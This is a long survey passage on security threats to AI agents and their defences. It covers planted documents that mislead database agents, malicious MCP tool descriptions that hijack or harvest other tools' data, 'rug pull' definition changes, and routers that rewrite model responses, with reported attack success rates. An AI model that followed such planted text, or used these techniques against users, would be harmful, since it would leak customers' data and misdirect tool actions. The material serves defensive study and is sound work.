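Wang and colleagues' 2026 results mainly concern whether agents accept false information. In one test, they planted a document whose rule for calculating a figure contradicted the database, and counted the attack as successful if the agent's answer came within 10% of the attacker's target. The table compares this attack with their others on four open-source agents and two commercial ones.

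| Attack | Open-source agents | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL planted in stored fields | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| False claim of wider access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| False facts in database fields and descriptions | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| Document that contradicts the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| Forged policy document | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |

Databricks' agent blocked every planted command in these tests but usually treated a planted document as true. Resistance to prompt injection is therefore a poor guide to resistance to false information. The lowest figures in the last three rows come from DataInterpreter, an agent that often failed to connect to the database, so they aren't evidence of a good defence.

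False facts in database fields succeeded less often, partly because agents often never read those fields. The BigQuery test gave the agent the document as plain text, so the 84% figure estimates only how often agents believe what they read. An attacker who had to get one passage retrieved from a large store would probably succeed less often.

The results also depended on the model. On DB-GPT, the contradictory document fooled DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52% of tests and the other three models in 8–12%, but forged policies fooled all four in 28–44%. Wang and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which sources take precedence. For example, the shop's software could take the refund period only from a database table that managers control, even if a retrieved document gives a different one.

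### What the database can enforce

Database permissions can block a query no matter how persuasive the text that prompted it. The simplest control is a read-only account. Pedro and colleagues gave their application two connections, one with full rights for its ordinary work and a read-only one for the chatbot. The chatbot could then not change or delete anything, but it could still read every row of any table it had permission to open.

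A *view* is a stored query that behaves like a table and limits what the agent can read. The shop can use one to give the agent names, email addresses and order numbers while withholding the tables behind them. *PIMENTO* (2026) uses a model to translate written privacy rules into views. The database then makes each access decision without a model. It would enforce a mistranslated rule as reliably as a correct one, so somebody needs to check the views before use.

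Row-level security adds a condition to every query based on who is asking, so a customer who requests all email addresses gets only her own. Pedro and colleagues built an equivalent outside the database. Their program replaced each sensitive table in the model's query with a subquery containing only the permitted rows, which added 1.87 milliseconds on average. Row-level security depends on knowing the real user, which a shared account hides. The application itself therefore has to pass the user's identity to the database, in a form that the model's SQL can't change. If the agent in the Supabase demonstration had connected with the support staff's role, the database would have blocked it from reading the token table.

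Limits on running time and returned rows contain other kinds of harm. One query in Wang and colleagues' tests required pairing every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another table that size. The agent had no way to cancel it and stopped responding for 30 minutes.

Row limits do little against someone who combines totals. Suppose S(A) is the total spending of a group of customers A. Anyone who can also get the total without customer *i* can calculate her spending exactly:

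xᵢ = S(A) − S(A \ {i})

Two queries can together reveal protected data even if each returns a single number and covers thousands of people, so a rule requiring large groups would allow both. When Wang and colleagues chose sequences of permitted queries to reconstruct protected data, they succeeded in 8–44% of tests on open-source agents, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. A reliable defence would have to track earlier answers, for example by limiting how much a session may reveal in total.

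### FlowGuard

Access rules say which rows someone may read but not how a query may combine them. FlowGuard, which Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) present in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, enforces rules about combinations by rewriting each query before the database runs it. The rules refer to a result's *provenance*, the input rows from which the database derived it. If a query joins row *a*₁ with rows *b*₁ and *b*₂ and adds up the results, the provenance of the output *o* is

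prov(o) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂

In the expression a₁b₁ + a₁b₂, multiplication means rows were joined, and addition means several combinations contributed to the result. To save time, a database may run the same query in a different order, which gives a₁(b₁ + b₂). The two expressions are equal, but a rule that counted their terms would give different answers. FlowGuard always applies its rules to the expanded form, so the verdict doesn't depend on how the database runs the query.

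Recording full provenance can slow a query by orders of magnitude. FlowGuard avoids this by calculating only what a rule needs. Take a rule that members of the public may see a statistic only if at least three people contributed to it. FlowGuard changes the query so that the database will:

1. keep each person's ID through the early steps, even if the original query would have dropped it;
2. count the distinct IDs while it calculates the statistic;
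3. attach the current user's role to the result;
4. remove any row with fewer than three contributors if that role is "public".

Since this happens after the model has written its query, a hijacked model can't skip the check.

Another sample rule addresses planted instructions. Every row gets a marker showing whether its text has been checked, and new text from users or agents starts as unchecked. The rewritten query drops any result that derives from an unchecked row. The rule is only as reliable as the check, which might be a person's review or a simple pattern filter. The rule also removes whole rows, so if the shop kept delivery notes in the same row as the customer's email address, one unchecked note would hide the address too. Keeping the notes in a separate table would solve that.

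Summers and colleagues timed FlowGuard on a subset of TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, with one rule in force. They report roughly zero overhead for most queries, and at least ten times less than with systems that record provenance. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) reports similarly good results for a successor, Passant, on five database engines. On one of them, DuckDB, all but one query slowed by less than 10%. Those tests used rules that removed no rows, which should be the slowest case because discarding rows early saves work. Passant doesn't yet cover queries that use negation or recursion.

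FlowGuard and Passant both examine one query at a time, so neither would stop someone from subtracting one permitted total from another. They also lose track of data once the model paraphrases it. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) has since extended the checks to an agent's tool calls.

### The support agent's lookup

For the shop's task, a programmer can write one parameterised query that takes an order number and returns the customer's name and email address, so the model doesn't need to write SQL. The query would run on a read-only account, through a view without payment details or delivery notes, and return at most one row.

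The application should copy the order number from the employee's request. If the model supplied the number, text on the supplier's page could make the agent look up a different customer. Row-level security under the employee's identity wouldn't prevent that if support staff are allowed to see every customer's records. The agent's access has to match the task, which is narrower than the employee's job. If the shop wants the model to write queries for less predictable questions, a FlowGuard rule could require every result to derive only from the data of the customer in the current request.

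The agent could still leak one customer's name and address, because it has an email tool and text on the supplier's page could cause it to send them to the wrong person. The database released that record correctly but cannot control where it goes next.

The customer also typed her own name, but limits on length and permitted characters leave little room for instructions in that field. Delivery notes are harder to restrict, and some tasks need them. Pedro and colleagues found in tests that neither read-only access nor query rewriting stopped a planted record from changing the chatbot's answer. A second model that inspected the results did, but they consider it only a partial defence because an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

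Exposing one record per task can also add up. If hostile text stays on the supplier's page for a month, it can expose a different customer's record each time an employee asks about a part. The database's logs would show nothing unusual, because the shop had asked for every lookup.

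## How can one tool read or change another tool's data?

Once the database returns the customer's record, the model may copy details from it into a call to any other tool. The other tools normally can't open the record themselves, but their suppliers can partly influence what the model writes.

### How a description affects other tools

A tool's definition consists of a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a list of the arguments it accepts, usually with a note on each. According to *MCP*, an account of the protocol on the security blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic's Claude application launches each MCP server the user has set up on startup, requests the definitions of that server's tools, and inserts them into the model's system prompt.

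One can write the model's choice at each step as

(t, a) = f(S ∥ d₁ ∥ … ∥ dₙ, q, O)

where S is the developer's instructions, d₁ to dₙ are the definitions of the *n* installed tools, *q* is the user's request and O is the results so far. The model *f* returns a tool *t* and its arguments *a*. Since all the definitions feed into every choice, a sentence in one tool's description can change what the model passes to a different tool, even if the model never calls the first one. The supplier's text also sits in the system prompt, which an attacker who can only edit web pages can't reach.

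Tool descriptions often have legitimate reasons to influence how a model uses other tools. For example, an address checker may need to run before a tool that books couriers, and its description should mention that. A model that ignored all such hints would make more mistakes, so models can't simply reject every description that refers to another tool.

### Harvesting and polluting

*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025) studies how a malicious supplier could exploit these hints. *Harvesting* means that one tool obtains data that another tool produced or that the agent holds. *Polluting* means that one tool alters another tool's input or output. In the paper's threat model, the attacker publishes a tool that does something useful, and a developer installs it alongside others. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent uses or how the developer built the agent.

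The attacker first hijacks the agent's workflow so that the model calls the malicious tool immediately before or after a chosen target tool. A tool that runs before the target can change the target's input, and one that runs after it can receive the target's output and return an altered version. In both cases, the model passes the data between the tools and treats the extra call as part of the task.

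Li and colleagues collected 281 tools from the public repositories of LangChain and LlamaIndex between October 2024 and March 2025. They tested the 66 that they could run without paid accounts or elaborate setup. Chord, an automated system built on GPT-4o, created a malicious companion tool for each target and gave an agent tasks that required the target. It ran five rounds with the companion placed before the target and five with it placed after. The researchers counted a target as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one round, and they confirmed the successes by hand.

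Chord hijacked workflows involving 50 of the 66 tools, or about 75%. It harvested data from 48 (72%) and polluted the data of 45 (68%). The detailed results show that the last two percentages are shares of all 66 tools, although the paper's introduction presents them as shares of the hijacked tools. Among the 50 hijacked tools, the rates were 96% for harvesting and 90% for polluting. The exposed data included users' documents and physical addresses. In one polluting test, an agent that needed Netflix's share price looked up Nike's instead.

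The 75% figure uses a lenient threshold of one success in five rounds. For LangChain tools, the median harvesting rate was 100% when the malicious tool ran first but only 30% when it ran second. The agent also had the malicious tool installed in every test, so the 75% describes how many ordinary tools could become targets and doesn't measure how often attackers target them.

The researchers repeated the attacks on ten of the hijacked tools with four existing defences. Three target prompt injection: Spotlighting, an injection detector, and a filter that removes tools the task doesn't need. The fourth uses a model to strip unnecessary data from tool calls. When the malicious tool ran first, harvesting succeeded in 49% of attempts without a defence and 50–59% with one. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to random variation. Spotlighting and the detector target injected instructions, but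 the malicious tools returned plausible data that contained none. The tool filter prevented more hijacking than the other defences, but it sometimes removed the tool that the user needed.

### Results on newer models

Later studies tested newer models against other kinds of malicious tools. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran attacks through working MCP servers. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of its context an agent would pass to a malicious tool as arguments.

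| Study | Setting | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, October 2025 | 2,000 cases covering 12 types of attack by tools or retrieved data | Ten, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.35% success on average; 76.5% for tools that request information they don't need |
| Lee and colleagues, June 2026 | A third-party script on a web page replaces or adds tools during four kinds of task | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94–100% for replaced tools; 36–61% for the main attacks using misleading definitions |
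| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 | One malicious tool among a user's harmless ones | Seven, including GPT-5.1; also Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 chose the malicious tool in 67–85% of cases, Claude Code in 22 of 100 |

The ContextLeak percentages measure only how often the model selected the malicious tool. When it did, it usually passed the tool nearly everything the attacker wanted. GPT-5.1's arguments reproduced the user's request with an average similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the malicious tool was usually the first and only one called, so it obtained the user's words or the list of installed tools, not another tool's results. Li and colleagues' experiment is therefore more direct evidence that one tool can obtain another's output. Claude Code's lower rate is hard to interpret because that test used a different attack sample and gave the agent 20 tools to choose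 from.

In the MCP benchmark, GPT-5 resisted some attacks much better than others. It followed instructions in a tool's response that were disguised as the user's in only 0.33% of cases, but it supplied information the tool didn't need in 98.75%. The benchmark's example of such information is the name of the agent's language model, which is far less sensitive than a customer's address. The 98.75% figure mostly shows that models fill in whatever fields a tool defines. When agents could also choose a harmless version of the tool, and the malicious one was described as better, the average rate across all ten models was 42.5%.

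GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed instructions in a tool's description more often than instructions in its response. The other seven models did the opposite. One possible explanation is that developers have trained some models to distrust tool results but still treat tool definitions as part of the system prompt.

In the WebMCP tests, agents finished only 17–18% of tasks when a script had replaced a legitimate tool, so a user would probably notice a problem. When the script instead added a tool with a misleading definition, agents finished 81–85% of tasks, and the data leaked during a task that seemed to go well. Results depended heavily on the test setup. When a tool's only misleading text was a label marking it as read-only, agents chose it in 87% of runs in one experiment and 6% in another that used different tool names and more tasks.

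Li et al., Zhang et al. and Jia et al. all suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at using tools and following instructions. The evidence is mixed. Under attack, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 completed similar shares of their users' tasks (84% and 86%), but attacks succeeded 37% of the time against GPT-5 and 61% against DeepSeek-V3.1. Lee et al. found that misleading descriptions worked 59% of the time on the newer models they tested, compared with 74% on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replacing a tool worked almost as well on the newer models as on the older ones. A better model can't help much against replacement, because the new tool has the name of the one the model meant to call.

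### Why one approval isn't enough

Many applications ask the user to approve a tool at installation, but that approval may not cover later changes to the tool. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a second server that offered a harmless tool. After the user approved the second tool, the server changed the tool's description. The new description altered how the agent used the WhatsApp tool, causing it to send the user's message history to an outsider in an ordinary WhatsApp message.

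The agent never called the malicious tool. Sandboxing its server would not have helped, because the server only had to supply a description. The application asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number, and the user had to scroll to see the full text. In an earlier notice, Invariant Labs reported that Cursor hid part of a tool's input even in its expanded confirmation view.

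Security researchers call this kind of change a "rug pull". According to *MCP-38*, a threat taxonomy from March 2026, the protocol had no built-in integrity check for tool definitions, and current clients did not alert users when one changed. The supplier could also leave the definition alone and change the code behind it, or redirect the tool to another server. An honest supplier may change the code unknowingly by installing a compromised library update.

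Microsoft (2026) gives a hypothetical example of this pattern in which a company's finance team adds an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. The person responsible for the agent approves the service without a separate security review. A later update to the service's description adds an instruction to send the service unpaid invoices. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the changed description takes effect without further review unless something in the setup triggers a new approval. Microsoft reports seeing the underlying techniques used in 2026 against a growing range of business agents, though it names no victim.

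The protocol's July 2026 revision lets clients cache a server's tool list for a period the server chooses, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. Caching reduces traffic and may delay when clients see a change to the list, but it doesn't make them ask for approval when the cached copy expires.

### Pinning and signing definitions

A client can *pin* a tool by storing a fingerprint of the definition that the user approved:

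h = H(name ∥ description ∥ arguments)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns text of any length into a short value that changes if even one character of the text changes. The client recalculates the value before using the tool and stops if it differs from *h*. This would have blocked the changed description in the WhatsApp demonstration.

The fingerprint has to cover the text the model will receive. Li and colleagues showed that a tool can load its description from a remote server at run time, so a developer who pins only the version of the tool's code may still get a new description. Honest suppliers also revise their descriptions. Users are more likely to spot a problem if the client shows them exactly what changed than if it only asks for approval again.

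A digital signature adds proof of who wrote the definition. *ETDI* (2025) proposes that the supplier sign the tool's name, description, arguments, version and required permissions with a private key. The client then checks the signature with the matching public key and rejects a definition that someone else has altered. Approved versions are meant to stay fixed, so any change requires a new version. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes a registry that stores the keys, signed definitions and a log of changes. It recommends checking signatures when the client loads a tool and again at each call. The check at each call matters if tools can change during a session, as they can in WebMCP.

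A dishonest supplier can sign a misleading tool definition, and pinning will then preserve it. Neither signing nor pinning protects the definition after it leaves the client, so a service between the client and the model could still alter it. The biggest gap is that both checks cover only the definition, while the code that handles the data may run on the supplier's own server.

*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tool's behaviour changes while its pinned version stays the same. The researchers sent test inputs to 59 tools on 16 published MCP servers eleven times over eleven weeks, and seven tools began to respond differently. The paper doesn't report that any of these changes were malicious, but comparing hashes of the tools' definitions would not have detected any of them.

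ProbeID instead records a trusted tool's responses to many test inputs when the user approves it. Later it sends the tool a secret random selection of those inputs, ignores details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and compares the responses. Suppose a changed tool gives a different response to a fraction γ of the possible inputs. If the test draws *m* inputs independently and requires exact matches, the chance of missing the change is

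P(miss) = (1 − γ)ᵐ

A check that runs a tool on 32 stored inputs has about a 3% chance of missing a change that affects one input in ten, but a 72% chance of missing one that affects one in a hundred. In Chen and colleagues' tests with 32 inputs, eight altered tools passed 0.6% of checks. Two others passed every time because none of the stored inputs triggered the altered behaviour. Adding the check to a working agent reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out of 16.

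Comparing a tool's responses with an earlier recording can't detect a tool that returns the right answer and also sends a copy of its input to someone else. The recording is useless if the tool was already compromised when it was made. The method is also awkward for tools that take actions, since testing the shop's email tool this way would require sending test emails.

### What registry review can catch

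A registry or marketplace can inspect tools before users install them. Scanners check tool descriptions for signs of planted instructions, but Jia and colleagues' malicious descriptions had no obvious signs. Four detectors, including one made for MCP, missed 97–100% of them. The detectors' false alarm rates were also low, at 2% or less, because they rarely flagged any tool, harmless or malicious.

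Reviewers can also inspect the code. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) built 1,300 small malicious tools and hid harmful functions in another 5,727 real ones. The existing scanners they tested, including general malware scanners and ones made for agent tools, missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. If the supplier runs the code on its own server and offers only a connection, reviewers can't read the code. They can run the tool and watch what it does, but the supplier may activate the harmful behaviour later or only for certain users.

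A review also goes out of date. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked descriptions in an MCP registry for 89 days. It found that a registry that mainly rechecks tools with a history of changes will miss too many changes to other tools. It recommends tying each review to the exact text reviewed and regularly rechecking the whole registry. The study covered only published descriptions, so it doesn't show how often the running tools changed.

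### Separate contexts and fewer fields

Hu and colleagues point out that a tool installed on the user's computer usually inherits the agent's access to files, including its saved memory and login credentials. Such a tool can read another service's data without going through the model. Running each tool in its own sandbox prevents this, but the WhatsApp demonstration shows that one tool's description can still affect other tools if the model sees all the tools together.

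A stronger design also gives each tool a separate model context. One tool's description then can't directly influence a call to another, and each tool's results stay in its own context until the agent's software passes them on. IsolateGPT, a system discussed by Li and colleagues, isolates tools this way and asks the user before a tool can access resources such as the chat history. Asking the user works well when a tool requests something clearly unrelated to its job. But most multi-step tasks require some data to move between tools, and a user may not find it odd that an address checker requests an address. Isolation also can't prevent a tool from misusing data it legitimately receives.

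The shop can limit the damage by deciding in advance which fields each tool may receive. Lee and colleagues tested this in their WebMCP experiment, using software that intercepted every call to a third-party tool and passed on only permitted arguments. To stop one tool from replacing another, the software also tied each tool's name to the website or script that first registered it, and rejected later registrations of that name from elsewhere. The data leak rate fell from 36–100% to zero, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. The models still tried to call the malicious tools in most cases, so the protection didn't depend on their recognising an attack.

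The defence that stripped unnecessary data in Li and colleagues' tests had a similar aim but little effect. It used a model to judge whether the data in each call was relevant to the user's request, and the malicious tools requested relevant data. A fixed list of permitted fields doesn't depend on that judgment. However, Lee and colleagues tested their rules only on attacks they had designed, in four tasks and with a software imitation of WebMCP instead of a browser's built-in version. An attacker who knew the rules might find a permitted field that accepts free text.

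Strict limits can also break useful tools. Zhang and colleagues added a classifier that blocks risky calls, and it cut average attack success from 40.35% to 28.69%. It also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 56.50% to 48.91%, partly because a call can fail when a required argument is missing. They combine the two measures into one score:

score = tasks completed × (1 − attack success)

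The average score rose only slightly, from 33.70% to 34.88%, and GPT-5's fell from 52.99% to 46.73%. The score gives a leak and an unfinished task similar weight, which may not suit a shop that handles customers' addresses. A separate list of fields for each tool should cause fewer failures than a general classifier, but someone has to write each list and update it when the tool changes.

Suppose the shop adds an outside tool that converts delivery dates between time zones. The shop's software could send the tool only a date and two time zones, each in a fixed format, so the tool would never receive a customer's name. The tool's description could still cause the model to put private data in an email, because the email tool needs a free-text message. The software would have to take the recipient's address directly from the customer's record to keep that email from reaching an outsider. Even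 then, the date tool could return a wrong date, which would be emailed to the customer.

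## Who can intercept traffic between the agent, the model and the tools?

Pinning or signing a tool's definition protects it only until it leaves the shop's own software. The software then sends the definition to the model provider with the rest of the context, often through companies the shop didn't choose, and the model's tool calls come back the same way.

### Two encrypted connections instead of one

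An API router lets a company use many models through one address and one key. It checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, forwards the request and counts the tokens for billing. According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, OpenRouter, a large commercial router, handles roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

An ordinary router has one encrypted session with the application and another with the provider, so each message passes through it in plain text. The application checks only the router's certificate, not the provider's. The router decrypts the application's request *q* and sends a request *q*′ to the provider. It then decrypts the provider's response *r* and sends a response *r*′ to the application. If the router is honest and only forwards messages, *q*′ = *q* and *r*′ = *r*. TLS detects tampering within each session, but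 it does not check whether *q*′ matches *q* or *r*′ matches *r*.

Suppose the model writes a correct tool call to email the customer, and the router replaces her address with another one. The shop's software still receives a valid tool call over a secure connection, and the provider's records show the correct address. Training the model to resist injected instructions wouldn't help, because the router changes the call after the model writes it.

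### Malicious routers on sale

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published *Your Agent Is Mine*, a study of 428 routers. They bought access to 28 from online shops, including some on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen routers touched Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials that the researchers had planted, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet.

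About 2% of the routers therefore injected code, but that rate is for cheap and free services and is weak evidence about large commercial routers. It is also a minimum, because a test with a limited number of requests can miss a router that behaves normally until some condition is met. Two routers used such triggers to evade detection. The test would also have missed a router that copied a credential but never used it.

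An honest operator may unknowingly pass traffic to a dishonest one, for example by buying capacity that runs on a stolen key. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. They also set up poorly secured decoy routers, which handled two billion billed tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which contained 99 credentials. In 401 sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that carries out actions without asking the user, so a dishonest operator in the researchers' place could have run commands on those users' machines.

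### Running your own router

A company can avoid outside operators by running the router itself. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteLLM as the dominant open-source option, with over 240 million downloads of its packaged version. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) appeared on PyPI, the public index programmers use to install Python software. Both versions collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines they were installed on.

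Microsoft (2026) described another attack in August, in which an intruder took control of a running LiteLLM gateway. The intruder's code searched the gateway's settings for provider keys, database connection details, passwords and LiteLLM's own master key. A router keeps these secrets in one place, so anyone who breaks into it may reach other systems as well as the traffic. A company that runs its own router does not need to trust a stranger's service, but it has to secure the router and check its updates.

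### Agents that execute what they receive

Liu and colleagues counted malicious routers, and in July 2026 Fu and colleagues asked whether coding agents would carry out the responses such routers altered. They placed a router they controlled between the provider and four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) and used 400 harmful samples they had written by hand. For each task, they recorded the provider's response, the response the router delivered and the agent's action. Without added safeguards, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0%.

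That result probably reveals little about the quality of the models. The agent's software receives one response and has no copy of the original to compare it with. Permission prompts could let a person object, but Fu and colleagues note that most users of coding agents approve actions automatically.

The study then added two safeguards to Claude Code: a list of permitted actions, and a second model that reviewed each response. Both helped, but neither stopped the attacks completely. The list can't block a harmful action that uses a permitted command. The reviewing model receives only the altered response, *r*′, and if it connects through the same router, the operator can rewrite its verdict too.

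Liu and colleagues tried a policy check that blocks by default, a screen for unusual responses, and a tamper-evident log. Xie and colleagues report that attackers could get around each of them, and that no check on responses can protect secrets in a request that has already been sent. The shop's agent is easier to protect than a coding agent because it needs only a few kinds of action. For example, taking the recipient's address directly from the customer's record defeats both a misleading tool description and a router that changes the address.

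### Two million planted secrets

The companies that run the models can also leak data. HD Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, tested them with *canary tokens*, unique fake secrets whose use reveals that someone read them. Moore (2026) reported the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* on 19 November.

From July to November the team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and credentials that appeared nowhere else, including AWS keys for empty accounts. If somebody opened a link or tried a credential, the team could look up which prompt it came from. When a request passes through several companies, such use shows that someone on the path read the request, but the team may have to compare different paths to find out who.

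Attackers had broken into at least three providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. During a few short periods in late October, the attacker copied every request the researchers sent to one provider. These included requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. Within hours the attacker was testing some of the stolen AWS keys, searching the accounts for more secrets and trying to add new users. The providers were also serving real customers, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those customers' requests too.

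In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests used Zero Data Retention (ZDR), a setting under which the provider promises not to routinely store the prompt or response after processing it. An intruder can still copy a request while the provider is processing it.

Other leaks needed no intrusion. One marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and that reseller can log it. Dragos traced several people who read these requests to home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' test servers. The same person also got a planted key through a different router, which had been forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. One seller was also adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

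Dragos reports that the systems of an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. They did so for about two-thirds of the requests marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection". Prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models triggered the same visits.

The use of a stolen key is much stronger evidence of theft than a visit to a link. A visit may come from automatic security software, so it shows only that a system processed the prompt, not that a person read it. People were clearly involved in one case, where someone posted a prompt's link in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Canary tokens also can't detect someone who reads the data but never uses it, so the study gives only a minimum for how much data leaks.

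### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On 22 November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, the access points that providers offer for particular models. The researchers had flagged some of these, and OpenRouter cut the rest as a precaution (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers. It is also adapting the canary method for continuous testing, and endpoints must pass validation to regain ZDR eligibility (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

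OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, an article in German, points out that neither company has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into. Several providers have published explanations of their own:

| Provider | Explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
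| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was handling customers' requests without its full protections. | One model, through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax, the developer of the model. | No dates given |
| MiniMax | A security system extracted web links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them. | Included requests marked ZDR |

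MiniMax says it has turned the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it has confirmed and deleted the links from its security logs. It found no sign that anyone else had obtained prompts or responses. Opening a link can still do harm, because some links to private documents give access to anyone who has them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed.

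The leak at Together AI began when an agent made a mistake while working on the company's own code. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) says the leak affected a subset of prompts. The company has since made zero data retention (ZDR) the default for new accounts, which should leave fewer stored prompts that could leak.

### What tool calls reveal on their own

The shop could connect directly to a trustworthy model provider and still reveal a good deal to the companies that run its tools. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how much a tool server can infer about a request it never sees. The attacker is a "semi-honest" server, which runs every tool correctly but also analyses the calls. For example, a server that receives a query about normal blood pressure and another about low-salt recipes can guess that the user has high blood pressure.

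IntentMiner uses a language model to analyse each call in stages. It guesses the purpose from the tool's name and description, adds details such as names and places from the arguments, and then checks the guess against the result. For a task with *n* calls, it combines the guesses I₁ to Iₙ into one:

I = F(I₁, …, Iₙ)

The researchers tested this on ToolACE, a dataset of simulated conversations, 1,043 of which involve tool calls. Three other language models judged whether each guess matched the user's original request. The average match rate ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on which of six models made the guesses. The paper's headline figure of "over 85%" comes from the best of the six.

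These figures probably overstate what one server could learn in practice. The attacker in the tests saw every call in a task, but the shop's database lookup and email tool might belong to different companies, and each would see only the calls to its own tool. Some requests are also easy to guess because the tool receives nearly the whole request as arguments, such as the city and date for a weather forecast. But a server that handles the same user for months could combine information from many tasks, which the experiment didn't test.

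Encryption can't prevent this, because the server needs the arguments to do its work. The shop can send fewer arguments or run sensitive tools on its own machines, but the email service will still learn which customers are waiting for which parts.

### What each remedy covers

Protecting the path to the model involves several problems, and the available measures solve different ones:

| Measure | What a router's operator can read | What the operator can change unnoticed | What an intruder at the provider can read |
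|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the provider | No router on the path | No router on the path | Everything |
| Responses signed by the provider | Everything | Nothing covered by the signature | Everything |
| Secure enclave in the router | Length, timing and usage figures | Nothing in the request or response | Everything |
| Secure enclave at the provider | Whatever travels outside the encryption | Whatever travels outside the encryption | Little, unless the enclave's software has a flaw |

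A direct connection is the simplest option. The application checks the provider's own certificate and sets up one encrypted session, so no intermediary can change *q* to *q*′. The company loses the single bill and automatic switching between providers. It also has to check that the provider runs the model itself, because Dragos found hosts that passed requests on to the model's developer.

Customers who stay with OpenRouter can restrict where it sends their requests. One setting limits routing to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. Another can exclude providers that may store data, but it allows them by default. Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on customers' data, but not those that only store it. Dragos also advises customers to choose their own providers and check that the settings actually change the route.

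Whatever the route, the shop can keep passwords and keys out of the context. Its software can attach a database password when it runs a query, so the model never needs to see it. That would have protected the kind of secret Dragos's thieves were looking for, but not customers' names and addresses.

### Signed responses

Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the customer and the model, and Fu and colleagues conclude that providers need to support one. A signature scheme could work as follows:

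1. The provider publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key *K* secret.
2. The application adds a random number to its request *q*, so that no two requests are the same.
3. The provider signs a fingerprint of the request it received together with a fingerprint of its response.
4. The router forwards the response and the signature.
5. The application recalculates both fingerprints and checks the signature before it runs any tool call.

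With H for the hash function that produces the fingerprints, the signature is

s = Sign(K, H(q) ∥ H(r))

If the router changes the response, H(*r*′) won't match the signature. The signature must also cover the request, because otherwise the router could send the model a different request and deliver the model's correctly signed answer to that one. The random number prevents the router from reusing an old answer.

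Signing would make some routers less useful. Many translate requests from one provider's format into another's, which would cause the signature check to fail. Models usually send responses in pieces, and the application would have to wait for the signature before acting on a tool call. The router could still read everything, so signatures protect integrity but not confidentiality.

### AEGIS

Xie and colleagues' system AEGIS, published in June 2026, protects both and requires no changes from providers. It relies on a *hardware enclave*, a region of a processor whose contents even the machine's operating system can't read or modify. Only the part of the router that carries requests and responses runs inside the enclave. Login, billing and the choice of account stay outside, under the operator's control.

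The enclave also has to prove what it is running, through a process called *remote attestation*:

1. The developers publish the router's code and a recipe that lets anyone build exactly the same program from it.
2. The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, reviews the code, builds it and stores its fingerprint.
3. When the application connects, the enclave's hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the running program, a fresh random number and the key for this connection.
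4. A small program on the customer's side checks the signature, the fingerprint and the key. It sends the request only if all three are correct.
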